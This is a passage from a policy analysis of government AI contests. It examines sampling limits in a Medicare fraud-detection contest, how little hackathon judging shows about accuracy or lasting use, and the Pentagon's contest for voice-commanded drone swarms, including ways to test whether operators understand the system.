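With so few patients, an honest provider can get a high risk score by chance. Suppose that 10,000 honest providers each have 200 patients and supply wheelchairs to 20 of them, or 10%. On average, one of those 20 patients will be in the sample. But about 750 of the providers will have three or more by chance, and will seem to supply wheelchairs to around 30% of their patients or more. A dishonest provider who bills for 60 wheelchairs would also have about three in the sample, and so would be hard to distinguish from those 750. The sample also has a 19% chance of including at most one of the 60, which would make the dishonest provider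 look no more suspicious than a typical honest one.

A model can reduce false alarms by pulling small providers' figures towards the average for their peers, but it will then miss more small frauds. Giving extra weight to large sums of money has a similar effect. This is another point in favour of Milliman's approach, because the top of its ranking is probably less affected by sampling luck than the top of a ranking based only on unusual rates.

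Sampling impairs network analysis more. Investigators look for groups of providers who share an unusual number of patients, because a crooked doctor may order equipment that a crooked supplier then bills for. Several finalists, including Milliman and MindPetal, searched for such links. Two providers who share 40 patients have a 13% chance of sharing none in the sample and a 40% chance of sharing at most one. In a ring of five providers where each pair shares a different 40 patients, all ten links would appear in the sample only about a quarter of the time.

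The sample can also make an ordinary relationship look suspicious. About 9% of pairs that share 10 patients will share two or more in the sample, and so look much like a typical pair that shares 40. Pairs of neighbouring practices with a few patients in common are probably far more common than fraud rings, so the false links could easily outnumber the real ones.

Very large schemes would still show up in a 5% sample. In a September press release, CMS (2026) describes a Florida supplier that billed for catheters for 500 patients on one day in December 2025 and 777 the next. The sample would contain about 25 of the first day's patients and 39 of the second day's. But that supplier submitted $18.4 million in claims in those two days, while the finalists worked on records that were at least ten months old. The contest didn't test whether a system could flag fraud before Medicare paid, which CMS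 has made its main aim.

CMS could have avoided the sampling problem without handing over more patients' records. Like the sepsis organisers, it could have run the entries itself, on all its claims, inside its own network. Cormac, another finalist, said it had designed its system to move into a secure CMS environment.

### The case for calling it market research

CMS would probably reply that this asks too much of the contest. The contest's web page, *Crushing Fraud Chili Cook-Off Competition*, describes it as "a market-based research challenge". The agency wanted to learn how ready companies were to apply explainable AI to Medicare claims. Brandt told the finalists that CMS had talked to more than 100 outside organisations and needed a better way to evaluate their ideas.

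The contest seems to have worked well as market research. CMS offered no prize, but it received 259 proposals from companies and universities in 34 states and the District of Columbia, and saw ten approaches applied to real claims. The finalists reported seven kinds of suspicious behaviour, most often billing for unnecessary services. Some also considered how people would use their systems. Visual Connections started from the daily work of fraud analysts, and a team from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco focused on eye care, where its clinical experts could judge which unusual patterns made medical sense. A panel is a good way to decide which of these ideas deserve a closer look.

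The contest is harder to defend as market research once there is a single winner. Before the finalists were known, Brandt had said that some of them, possibly including the winner, might receive contracts. Milliman said in a press release after winning that CMS recognised its approach as "the most effective and scalable". The panel could not establish which system was most effective at finding fraud. CMS could have published what it learned about all ten finalists without naming a winner, or stated that the award didn't certify accuracy.

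### What followed in 2026

It is unclear whether CMS is using Milliman's system. GovCIO Media & Research reported in December 2025 that the agency would use it, but didn't attribute this to anyone at CMS. In March 2026 Brandt told Congress only that the contest's insights and tools "will guide us". HHS's *Promoting Program Integrity*, a plan for 2026 and 2027, lists the contest among CMS's milestones. Neither account of the contest mentions a contract with Milliman, a pilot of its system or an error rate. Milliman has said its system reduces false positives, but hasn't given a figure.

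Another finalist, basys.ai, did get some related work. In February 2026 CMS awarded ePathUSA, the only bidder, a two-year contract worth up to $4.28 million to test AI for processing medical records. OrangeSlices AI's *ePath wins CMS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies Testing support contract* reports that basys.ai is working with ePathUSA on it. Reading medical records is a different task from ranking providers by their claims, so the contract provides little evidence of how well the contest predicted anything.

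The consequences of a wrong flag have been growing. CMS can suspend payments to a provider while it investigates, and did so 537 times in 2025. In the first three months of 2026, it suspended payments to over 200 hospices and home health providers in California alone. By October, it hoped to quadruple suspensions over the next six months (Robles, 2026, *CMS hopes to quadruple provider suspensions over next six months, official says*). A rule proposed in November would make it easier to bar providers suspected of fraud from Medicare (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*). A small hospice that depends on Medicare could go out of business before anyone found that it had done nothing wrong.

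CMS reports its progress mostly in dollars saved and providers sanctioned. The HHS plan sets targets for savings and for the share of CMS's meetings that include messages about fraud, but none for how often the agency suspects the wrong provider. The closest figure to an accuracy rate comes from CMS's fraud "war room", which suspended payments to 249 providers and suppliers in 2025. CMS later revoked the billing rights of 127 of them, or 51%. The other 122 weren't necessarily innocent, since some may still have been under investigation, and a revocation doesn't prove fraud.

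Providers seem to have said little in public about the contest itself. LeadingAge told its members about the rules and dates without taking a position. CMS's wider request for ideas on fighting fraud drew more than 500 comments by the end of March. Lawyers and economists took an interest early. Jones, Fournier and Gilika (2025) placed the contest alongside the Justice Department's growing use of data to bring cases in *How Courts May Interpret Data-Driven Healthcare Fraud Suits*.

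### An audit that would measure accuracy

CMS could find out how accurate Milliman's system is by investigating a random sample of the providers it flagged and a random sample of those it didn't. Suppose that the system ranks a million providers and flags the top 0.5%, and the results are as follows:

| | Providers | Investigated | Fraudulent | Estimated fraudulent providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
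| Flagged | 5,000 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 1,500 |
| Not flagged | 995,000 | 500 | 5 (1%) | 9,950 |

The system's precision would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. CMS could then decide whether that was good enough. It might be fine for choosing whom to investigate but far too low for suspending payments automatically.

Recall would be 1,500 ÷ (1,500 + 9,950), or about 13%. This estimate is much less certain because it depends on just five frauds found among the unflagged providers. The true recall could be anywhere from about 6% to 31%. CMS could narrow the range by investigating more unflagged providers, especially those who bill the most or fall just below the cut-off, and then correcting for over-sampling them.

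The investigators shouldn't know which providers the system flagged, or they might look harder at those. Besides using claims data, they would need to check medical records, visit premises and talk to patients. CMS already does this in some cases. In one, patients told investigators that they had never heard of the company billing for their braces. In another, CMS found that none of one owner's 14 laboratories was operational. Many results would be less clear, so the investigators should record honest errors, unnecessary care and probable fraud separately. CMS should leave payments alone during the audit unless the investigators find strong evidence of fraud, since most of the unflagged providers will be innocent.

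The same audit should include a random sample from each of two simpler lists: the 5,000 highest-paid providers and the 5,000 that CMS's existing models rank highest. If 28% of the highest-paid providers turned out to be fraudulent, Milliman's 30% would hardly justify buying a new system.

The 700 investigations in the example are about 9% of the number CMS carried out in 2025, and the two extra lists could add as many as 400 more. The cost would be substantial, but small compared with the billions of dollars in payments that CMS suspends. The work would also take months, and CMS allowed two weeks between the final deadline and the announcement of the winner. The agency could have named its finalists in December and chosen a winner after the audit. It can still make an audit the first stage of any contract.

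## Government hackathons: what is judged and what survives

Judges at a hackathon usually have less to go on than the Medicare panel did. They watch a demo of a few minutes, of software mostly written in the previous few days, and often pick the winners the same day. Teams then abandon most of the prototypes within a week. Governments in Estonia and Singapore took up two of the AI tools described below, and in both cases a public body wanted the tool from early on. The better argument for hackathons is that they help officials find problems and people, even if nobody keeps the software.

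### From a sentence to a demonstration

A hackathon sponsor usually describes the problem in a sentence or a short paragraph and supplies some sample data, which may be synthetic (invented to resemble real records). At the end of the event, each team pitches its project for a few minutes. According to *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?* (Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb, 2020), a panel of experts usually judges the projects using criteria that the organisers announce before the event or as it begins, and sometimes the audience votes too. Typical criteria include novelty, feasibility and the quality of the presentation.

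GSA's *Federal AI Hackathon* page asked entrants in the July 2024 event to help "optimize federal websites and data for AI while enhancing human usability". The winning team built a new interface and an AI search engine for the National Science Foundation's database of research awards, according to *GSA AI-themed hackathon reimagines user experience for federal websites* (Lewis, 2024). Judges can see in a minute whether a page looks easier to use. To judge properly whether government data works better for AI systems, which was the other half of the task, someone would have to put many questions to several systems and check the answers.

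A good demonstration is weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose a team demonstrates an assistant that answers questions about benefits and gets one answer in ten wrong. If the judges ask it three questions, they have a 73% chance of seeing no mistakes. With an assistant that gets only one answer in 100 wrong, the chance is 97%, so the judges can hardly tell the two apart. In practice, the team often picks the questions and has rehearsed them. To be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, the judges would need to check about 300 typical questions and find no errors.

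Other qualities are even harder to see from the audience:

| | What a demonstration shows | What a longer test would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | A few answers | Checking hundreds of typical answers |
| Security | That the software runs | Specialists trying to break in or extract private data |
| Accessibility | How it looks on the presenter's screen | Disabled people using it with their own equipment, such as screen readers |
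| Upkeep | At most, a plan | Running it for months while the laws, data and AI models change |
| Effects on the public | A story about an imagined user | Comparing what happens to people with and without it |

When judges score an entry for feasibility, they are mostly guessing how it would do in the right-hand column.

### Innovation, procurement or engagement?

Many governments started holding civic hackathons to get people to use the data they had published. Johnson and Robinson (2014), in *Civic Hackathons*, asked whether these events were a source of innovation or a form of civic engagement, and whether they might also be a "backdoor" to government procurement. In a blog post with the same title, Johnson (2014) asked whether hackathons could replace the usual ways governments buy things, and who was taking part.

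Some officials saw contests as a substitute for purchasing. Governing's *$2 Million Worth of Software for $50,000* reports that Vivek Kundra, then chief technology officer of Washington, DC, favoured an open contest over lengthy and expensive procurement. If the city got $2 million of software for $50,000, most of the difference was the developers' unpaid work. The $2 million is a value placed on the software and does not show that anyone kept using it.

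Gregg (2015), a researcher at Intel, places civic hackathons in a history of "sacrificial labour" and links their popularity to economic constraint. This complaint is easy to overstate, since many people enjoy a weekend of coding and take part by choice. Unpaid work is a bigger problem when an agency relies on it for something it needs. Volunteers have no duty to fix the software next year, and no contract covers maintenance, as one would after a tender.

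### How long the projects last

Nolte and colleagues tracked what happened to 592 projects from 73 hackathons after the events ended. They found the projects on Devpost, a website where teams describe their entries. The hackathons were held in person in April and May 2018, and about 70% were for students. Six months later, the researchers checked the teams' code on GitHub for commits (saved changes).

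Over half the teams had written that they planned to continue, but only 35.3% of the projects had any commits after the event. The share still active fell to 17.1% by the sixth day and to 3.6%, or about 21 projects, after five months.

Winning made a difference, but not for long. The researchers gave each winning team a score:

Win score = 1 − (number of prizes ÷ number of teams)

Losing teams scored 0. A team that won one of three prizes at an event with 30 teams would score 0.9, and its odds of continuing in the first six days would be about 5.3 times those of a similar losing team. If the losing team had a 15% chance of continuing, the winner would have about a 48% chance. Beyond the first week, Nolte and colleagues found no link between winning and survival. Projects lasted longer if team members had varied skills suited to the technology, and if they planned to seek users or funding.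 So few projects survived that these longer-term results are fairly uncertain. Still, sponsors have little reason from these results to think that judges can pick out the projects that will last.

A larger study found a similar decline. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (2021) summarises an analysis of 11,889 projects from American student hackathons in 2018 and 2019. Teams made about 85% of their commits within the first month, and only 7% of projects showed any activity six months after the event.

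Commits are an imperfect measure of survival. If an agency rewrites a prototype on its own systems, the original code looks abandoned, and so does a small finished app that needs no changes. But a student who tidies the code before a job interview counts as continuing the project. Pieces of a project can also outlive it. *The Secret Life of Hackathon Code*, a study of 22,183 projects, found that about a third of the pieces of code written during hackathons turned up later in other projects.

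Sometimes other people take over the idea. *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) reports that in a study of five teams, about 70% of the members intended to continue their projects. None of them did, but two other groups planned to take projects over because they had similar products or plans. One interviewee thought a prototype needed another month's work to be "really usable".

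These studies mostly cover student events, so government hackathons could do better, but early results weren't encouraging. *Big Data, Small Apps* (Carr and Lassiter, 2016) examined three prominent American civic hackathons, including one at the White House, and found the results "remarkably small in both scope and users".

### Japan's law hackathons

Japan's Digital Agency, which provides the government's online database of laws, has held three hackathons for tools that help people draft, find or use laws. The hackathons are longer than most, and the agency has published enough about them to trace one winner over a year.

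At the first Law API hackathon, held by Japan's Digital Agency in November 2023, 14 teams had a week. Three outside experts each awarded one prize using their own criteria, which the agency listed in its report on the results, *法令APIハッカソンの結果について* (2023). In translation, a law professor judged entries on "spreading the law and promoting research", a lawyer on "invigorating business through legal work" and greater convenience for the legal profession, and the head of a legal technology company on "creating services and businesses that make use of technology". These criteria are reasonable, but none of them requires a tool to be right about the law.

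About 130 people took part in the second event, in February and March 2025, and 28 teams submitted work after a month. The Digital Agency set three themes in its call for entries: making legislative work more efficient, providing legal data to the public, and using the data to create new services. Its account of the results describes each winner under the headings "value created for society" and "novelty". Neither document gives marks or weights. On the final day, the judges commented on a one-minute video from each team. One of the three judges was an official who examines legislation at the Children and Families Agency, and so a likely user of such tools.

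The grand prize went to Lawsy, which answers legal questions by searching legislation and the web, ranking the results and writing a report. In its summary, the Digital Agency describes Lawsy as faster and more accurate than typical AI research tools, but gives no error rate. At least one judge tried Lawsy as well as watching the video, and praised the results. The agency had also warned entrants that the database behind its experimental interface was an excerpt from an old snapshot of the law, so a tool could do well in tests on that database alone and still miss recent amendments.

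At the award ceremony, the digital minister said he would like the government to adopt suitable entries after confirming they were safe. But the agency's terms ruled out releasing any entry as an official service and offered the winners no money. In its accounts of this event and the next, the agency doesn't report that any ministry adopted Lawsy.

The agency was already paying for similar work, so the hackathon doesn't look like a way to avoid procurement. On the opening day in 2025, a contractor demonstrated a generative AI legal support tool it was developing for the agency, and a different company had a contract to test such tools the following year. The volunteers still gave a lot of labour. If each of the 130 participants put in 20 hours, that would be 2,600 hours, more than a year's full-time work for one person.

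The Digital Agency improved the judging for the third event, which ended in March 2026. It left nearly six weeks between the deadline for entries and the final, which gave judges a chance to try the software properly, although the agency hasn't published any test results. Judges cut the 20 entries to ten, then questioned the finalists after their presentations.

Lawsy's team won the grand prize again, with a new tool called Lawsy Alerts that explains changes in the law. Under the rules, tools already on sale or published might not be eligible. This is fair to newcomers, but a team that spent the year testing and correcting last year's winning tool might have nothing to enter. If the government wants that work done, it will probably have to pay for it separately.

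Lawsy's creators had released its code, which a team called Digital Ohana combined with notes on legal interpretation and past answers to make LawAgent. The tool drafts replies for junior officials who handle legal questions, and it won the Digital Agency's 2026 prize for making legal work more efficient. An official could presumably learn more about LawAgent's accuracy by comparing its drafts with a few hundred past answers it hadn't seen than by watching another presentation.

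### Two tools that governments took up

Estonia declared a state of emergency over Covid-19 on 12 March 2020, and a hackathon called Hack the Crisis began the next day. Accelerate Estonia, a government policy lab, ran it with Garage48, which organises hackathons. According to Science Business, the organisers asked for "immediate responses to the crisis" and ideas for how the country could come out of the pandemic stronger. One organiser said the only cost was hosting a webinar. OECD (2020) records 96 ideas and 28 teams.

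One team built Suve, a chatbot that answered the public's questions about the virus. Computer Weekly reported that the government soon approved it, hoping to relieve call centres and counter false information. A month after the event, its head organiser told the technology conference Latitude59 that eight prototypes, including Suve, were already on the market. Eight out of 28 would be a high success rate, but the count is the organiser's own, and one of the eight was still in beta testing.

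The emergency helped Suve by giving it an immediate user with an urgent need. But the organisers asked for quick responses without specifying how often a health chatbot could safely be wrong, and a weekend was too short to find out. The government's approval shows that officials wanted the tool but does not show that its answers were accurate.

Singapore has the better example of lasting use. Open Government Products, a team of software developers inside the government, holds an annual hackathon for its staff, called Hack for Public Good. At one of these, five people built Pair, an add-on for Microsoft Word. The team's *Pioneering AI Solutions for Public Good* describes how Pair then became a chat assistant popular with public officers, and later a set of tools that includes a search engine.

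Pair's creators already worked for the organisation that would maintain it, and the public officers who tried it were their colleagues in government. They could therefore keep changing it in response to how people used it, which tested it for much longer than any pitch could. Pair's cost is harder to trace than its development, but even one year's salaries for five developers would be many times the $30,000 in prizes that NASA offered in its algae contest. The developers were also public employees, so the objection about unpaid labour mostly does not apply.

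Open Government Products' *Hack for Public Good 2025* (2025) counts 45 project teams that year and says that staff have continued developing hackathon products over the past five years. In June 2026, news coverage listed on the organisation's hackathon site reported a pilot that uses AI to translate government resources into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. A pilot is a sensible next step for such a tool, because a judge who doesn't read Tamil can't tell whether a fluent translation is correct.

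Without a team like this, a promising prototype may only lead to another prototype at the next hackathon. The City of Seattle describes a team that used what it learned from an AI checklist, prototyped at an earlier city event, to build a prototype chat tool for questions about building permits.

### What officials learn from the event

Defenders of hackathons mostly point to what happens at the events themselves. In *Civic Hackathons*, Robinson and Johnson (2016) interviewed six staff from Canadian cities and a public library with experience running them. The staff valued the events less for the apps than for the chance to meet people who used the city's data.

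In Toronto, participants wanted the city council's minutes and agendas. These were already online, but staff discovered that the public couldn't easily find them. At another event, a programmer asked why the city had packaged certain files the way it did. Staff changed the files, which made them faster to download and easier to use on phones. An interviewee in Kitchener recalled people asking for data the city hadn't thought of publishing. These improvements would last even if people stopped using the apps.

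Robinson and Johnson concluded that hackathons were more valuable to cities for engagement than as a source of free or subsidised labour. Their evidence is thin because they interviewed only people on the government's side, who had reason to speak well of their own events. They acknowledge that they didn't interview participants. But their examples are specific, and a city could check them against its own records.

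Japan's experience also supports the defence. Entrants in 2023 tested a prototype interface that lets software retrieve laws automatically, and by the third hackathon the agency was offering that version as a regular service. The agency had also run wider public tests, so the hackathon was only one source of feedback. The agency, not the contestants, built the interface, which has outlasted most hackathon projects.

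Hackathons can also introduce officials to useful people. Almost 90 people built tools alongside congressional staff at a hackathon in the US Congress in 2025, according to the Congressional Data Coalition. The US Marine Corps planned a four-day AI hackathon for September 2026 with the stated aims of producing prototypes and improving participants' understanding of AI (Vance, 2026, *Marine Corps to Hold Joint MCU-NPS AI Learning Initiatives Hackathon*). Participants could learn about AI even if they failed to produce prototypes.

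An agency that mainly wants to find problems and people should judge the event by the problems and people it finds. It could ask every team to list the faults they found in the data and the questions their tool got wrong, and give a prize for the most useful list. If the agency also wants working software, it needs an owner and a budget for that software before the event starts. *How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020), a planning guide, warns that most participants may not want to continue and advises organisers to identify and support those who do. The agency could then pay one or two of the teams that want to continue to test their software with real users for a few months before it decides whether to adopt anything.

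## Commanding drones by voice: a prize that leads to a contract

A team that wins a hackathon usually has to look for a government contract afterwards. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest and promised that companies passing a series of tests would go straight on to contracts to supply the military. Ten months later, the Pentagon had not published the results.

The contest is for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that would let one person command aerial drones, robot boats and ground vehicles together in plain English. Most military drones need at least one trained operator each, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which also ran xView2, launched the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), part of US Special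 Operations Command. Earlier Navy trials used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres, or drones following choreographed routes (Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*).

### Twelve days to enter

DIU announced the contest on 13 January and closed it to new entrants on 25 January (DIU 2026). Companies had to be ready to start testing within ten days of hearing they had been selected. They would go through increasingly difficult rounds, called sprints, over about six months. A company that failed a sprint was eliminated, and none could join after the first sprint began.

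The contest had five planned phases, according to Manson's *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*. The first involved only software, and later ones would use real vehicles. The last phases covered "target-related awareness and sharing" and then "launch to termination", so the contest moves from interpreting orders towards carrying out attacks.

The short deadline makes sense if DIU wanted products that already existed, and there were some. Primordial Labs, a small company in Connecticut, says it has field-tested voice-operated drones for Army special operators. The Pentagon also had reason to hurry because Replicator, an earlier programme to buy thousands of drones quickly, had missed its delivery goal. But twelve days gave companies little time to find partners or decide whether they wanted to do the work. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest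 After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google was selected but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources.

Eliminating companies after every sprint saves money because DIU stops working with those that can't deliver, but it can also eliminate good companies by chance. Suppose six companies start and each has an 80% chance of passing each of five sprints. Each company then has about a 33% chance of passing all five (0.8⁵). On average two would finish, but there is a 36% chance that at most one would, leaving the Pentagon without a competing bidder when it negotiates the price. Letting companies retake one failed sprint, or letting new ones join halfway through, would reduce this risk.

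### What the software has to do

DIU's guidance to companies gave examples of orders the software should handle, which Breaking Defense and Strachan, in *Team Players*, quote. NextGenDefense and AI Spectrum India describe further requirements. Parts of nearly all of them can be measured:

| Requirement | What a test could measure | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" | Share of such orders carried out correctly, including in noise | Very little |
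| Hold position "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo" | Whether the vehicles wait, and whether they react to a crossing | What counts as a threat |
| Shadow a vessel at 20 km and avoid its radar | Distance kept and time exposed | Which matters more if both are impossible |
| Work with existing vehicles after minimal modification | Hours of work for each new type of vehicle | How much is "minimal" |
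| Keep working when communications fail | Tasks completed with the link cut | Which tasks to abandon |
| Stay within limits set by the operator | Number of breaches | How serious each one is |
| Keep logs for later review | Whether the logs match what happened | Whether a reviewer can follow them |
| Prevent "false assumptions of control" | How often operators think they can recall a vehicle that is out of contact | How rare this has to be |

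Neither DIU's announcement nor the press reports give a pass mark for any of these. The pass mark matters because even a low error rate adds up over a mission. If the software gets 98% of orders right, an operator who gives 50 orders has only a 36% chance of finishing the mission without a software error. A short test, like a hackathon demonstration, could easily miss errors this infrequent.

The harder requirements involve orders that leave something out. Strachan points out that language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions, and that small differences in phrasing could change what the vehicles do. The software could ask when an order is unclear, but an operator under fire doesn't want to answer constant questions and may be out of contact. A good test would include orders with two reasonable readings and count both the wrong guesses and the needless questions. The people who give the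 orders are best placed to decide how many needless questions are acceptable to avoid one wrong guess.

Some defence officials told Manson that generative AI should only translate orders, not control how drones behave. OpenAI, which is supporting a bid by Applied Intuition, has limited its part to translation. This is a sensible precaution, but translating an order can require a tactical decision. "Avoid radar exposure" has to become a route, and if no route keeps the vehicles both hidden and within 20 km, the software has to choose which instruction to relax. A sprint that checked only whether the commands were valid would miss that choice.

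### Does the operator understand?

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, DAWG's director, said at the launch that the human must have a clear understanding at all times "of what the system is doing and why". This is the most important requirement and the hardest to test. It can't be met literally, because DIU wants the vehicles to keep working when out of contact, and an operator can't know what an unreachable drone is doing. A more realistic aim is for operators to know what information they are missing. The guidance comes close to this with its request for realistic information about communications and what the vehicles do on their own.

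Asking operators whether they felt in control would not be enough, since people can be confident and wrong. Researchers who study pilots have a better method. They freeze a simulation at random moments, blank the screens and ask questions. For the Orchestrator, they could ask:

- Where is each vehicle, and what is it doing?
- Which vehicles could you recall right now?
- What will the group do next if you say nothing?

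The testers would then compare the answers with the simulator's records. They should repeat the test with more vehicles each time, because someone who can follow five may not be able to follow fifty.

Testing whether operators know *why* the system did something takes another step, because a language model can give a plausible but false explanation. If the software reports that it sent a boat north to avoid a radar, the testers can rerun the scenario without the radar. If the boat still goes north, the explanation was wrong, and an operator who accepted it misunderstood the system.

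Testers could also make the software misread some orders on purpose, much as DARPA planted flaws in code, and see whether operators notice before the vehicles act. If operators caught 54 of 60 planted errors, the catch rate would be 90%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 80% to 95%. That might be acceptable for a surveillance flight but not for a strike. None of this would be very expensive in a simulator, and the first phase of the contest was all software.

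DIU may well be doing something like this. Emil Michael, its acting director, said companies would work "shoulder-to-shoulder" with operators and prove their software in an operational environment. Working alongside operators is much better than reading proposals, and it gives DIU a chance to learn early how they work, whereas Boston learned too late how its inspectors plan a day. But operators who spend months helping to develop a system will understand it better than those who receive it later. The final test should use people who have never seen the system, especially since the Pentagon wants ordinary troops to use it without special training.

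### Who decides, and who can check

DIU, DAWG and the Navy set the task. By November a team under Major Zack Laser was leading the work, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The Pentagon has not announced who judges the sprints. DIU has a lot of freedom under its standing procedure for buying commercial technology. It uses broader problem statements than a traditional tender, to allow for solutions it hadn't thought of, and it may choose companies that show more potential to advance its mission.

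Most of what the public knows about the entrants comes from anonymous sources. Manson reported that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were among a handful selected. A later Bloomberg story, reposted as UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, adds Palantir. It also reports that the Pentagon turned down Anthropic, which had concluded that its proposal stayed within the company's own limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic had applied while it was arguing with the Pentagon about those limits (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026)). Without published criteria and scores, outsiders can't tell whether it lost on technical grounds or because of the argument.

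Some of the secrecy is justified, because an enemy could use details such as how each system copes with jamming. But the Pentagon has been more open about similar work. It named the 25 companies chosen for a drone swarm event called Crucible 2 (Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). It also announced the winners of a September contest for small drones and plans to buy about 60,000 from them (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). It could do the same here and also publish how many companies passed each sprint and what kinds of test they took, without revealing any weaknesses.

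Secrecy also hides requirements that people might object to. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a separate Pentagon request for an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates". That request became public only because the news site sued for the documents. Nobody outside the Orchestrator contest can check whether the contest rewards something similar.

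On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon said it would publish the contest's results when the contest was complete, so the contest had already run longer than the planned six months. The Pentagon has not announced any sprint results, prizes or follow-on contracts, so there is no public evidence yet that the software works.

### From prize to purchase

DIU's launch announcement promised follow-on contracts but did not explain the legal basis for them. A DIU contest for robot boats that carry drones, which opened later in 2026, spells out the possible routes. DIU's *Suitable Warfighting Adaptive Payloads (SWAP-USV)* cites three sections of Title 10, the part of US law that covers the armed forces:

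| Section | What it lets the Pentagon do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 4025 | Award prizes | The contest counts as a competitive procedure |
| 4022 | Pay for a prototype, then buy it in quantity without another competition | The prototype project must succeed. Small or non-traditional suppliers must play a significant part, or there must be a one-third cost share |
| 4023 | Buy equipment for experiments and tests without another competition | The purchase must be for those purposes |

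In an ordinary tender, rivals can compete when the government buys. Under section 4022, a company can go from contest to prototype to mass production without competing again. If DIU uses this route for the Orchestrator, companies that missed the twelve-day window in January could be shut out of the market for years. The move to mass production also depends on a decision that the prototype has "succeeded", which is made by the agency that wants the product.

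A prize doesn't have to lead to a purchase. In 2025 DIU told entrants in a contest for low-cost sensors that it had no specific follow-on contract in mind, though they might advance to other opportunities (NSIN, the National Security Innovation Network). An agency can also hold a new tender after a contest, use the contest results as the technical evaluation, and compare bids only on price and terms. That keeps some competition and avoids repeating expensive tests. For this to be fair, the agency would have to announce the plan before the contest, test what it intends to buy, and let companies that weren't in the contest take the same test.

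A prize that leads to a contract also needs terms for intellectual property. The prize law that most civilian agencies use bars the government from taking any interest in an entrant's intellectual property without written consent. In the drone-boat contest, entrants keep their intellectual property and give DIU a limited licence to use it for testing and evaluation. DIU will negotiate with each company for any further rights. This encourages companies to enter, but it postpones the negotiation until DIU has picked a winner, which then has a much stronger bargaining position.

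The common command format may be the most valuable part of the Orchestrator to own. AI Spectrum India reports that the software must turn speech into a universal format and choose actions from a "playbook" for each type of vehicle. If one company owns the format and the playbooks, replacing its software could mean reconnecting every vehicle in the fleet. The contest rules should therefore give the government the right to share the format and playbooks with other suppliers, at a price agreed in advance. The government should also own the logs and test results, or it won't be able to compare the next product with this one.

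### How the drone-boat contest differs

The drone-boat contest offers up to $100 million in prizes, and DIU has budgeted another $200 million for follow-on deals. The published rules are far more detailed than anything DIU has released about the Orchestrator. A boat must have a range of at least 200 nautical miles, cruise at 10 knots or more, and carry at least two drones, including one able to deliver a 2 kg explosive payload. Each system then goes through two tests. The company operates it in the first, at a site of its choice. In the second, military users operate it at a government site, with jammed signals, manoeuvring targets and the government's own command network.

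DIU lists the reliability of whole missions and the operator's workload among its criteria. A system that performs well only when its makers operate it should do badly in the second event. Companies must hand over their training course so that the military operators can take it before scoring starts, which means the test covers the training as well as the equipment.

It also has three entry deadlines, so a company that wasn't ready by August 2026 could try again in the autumn or the following spring. That is much better than the Orchestrator's single twelve-day window.

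But the rules leave DIU plenty of discretion. Apart from the minimum figures, they set few pass marks and no weights. DIU may also add criteria during the second test event if users' needs change, which GSA's guide forbids civilian agencies to do. DARPA was fairer to entrants when it revised its scoring between rounds and published the new rules before the next round.

Entrants pay their own costs for the sea trials and must have a working system in the water within 29 days of selection. This favours established manufacturers, which DIU says it wants. In another contest with sea trials, DIU gave companies that reached the trials up to $250,000 towards their costs.

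### What the federal rules require

For most federal AI, a contest can't replace all the testing an agency must do. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. M-25-21 is strictest about "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using one, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in the real world, complete an impact assessment, and have that assessment reviewed by someone not involved in developing the system. The agency must then keep monitoring the system for harm and declining performance. M-25-22 directs agencies to test the products on offer where practicable, and to write contracts that let them keep checking performance.

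A contest could supply much of the evidence for the test before use if its conditions resemble the planned use and the agency buys the version it tested. xView2 would have fallen short of that standard because it included no unfamiliar disasters. The Medicare contest would also have fallen short if CMS made a fraud score its main reason for suspending a doctor's payments, because nobody measured accuracy. No contest can satisfy the duty to monitor a system after purchase. A high score also gives no information about the system's effects on the people it is used on, unless the organisers set out to measure them.

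The April 2025 memoranda don't apply to AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes the command and control of military forces and almost certainly covers the Orchestrator. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, as issued in 2023, called for realistic testing and for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Defense One notes that this standard of judgment is looser than direct human control of every vehicle. A sprint with real operators could provide some of the test evidence, but passing one that covered only formation orders would show very little about "launch to termination".

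### When passing a sprint is enough

The case for DIU's approach is fairly strong. The language models inside these systems change every few months, so an army that takes years to evaluate software will buy outdated versions. Operators trying the software can find problems in an afternoon that a written proposal would never reveal. If DIU buys only a few copies and they perform poorly, it can stop buying them.

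The danger is that companies and investors will treat passing a test as a promise of orders. Kevin Landtroop of Bravo, a winner of another Pentagon drone contest, said that selection gave the company a "rail-locked pathway" to orders for thousands or tens of thousands of drones and transformed its discussions with investors (Breaking Defense's *Five companies win DoD’s Drone Dominance small drone ‘Lethality Prize Challenge’*). Once a company has raised money and hired staff on that understanding, officials will find it much harder to say that a later test went badly.

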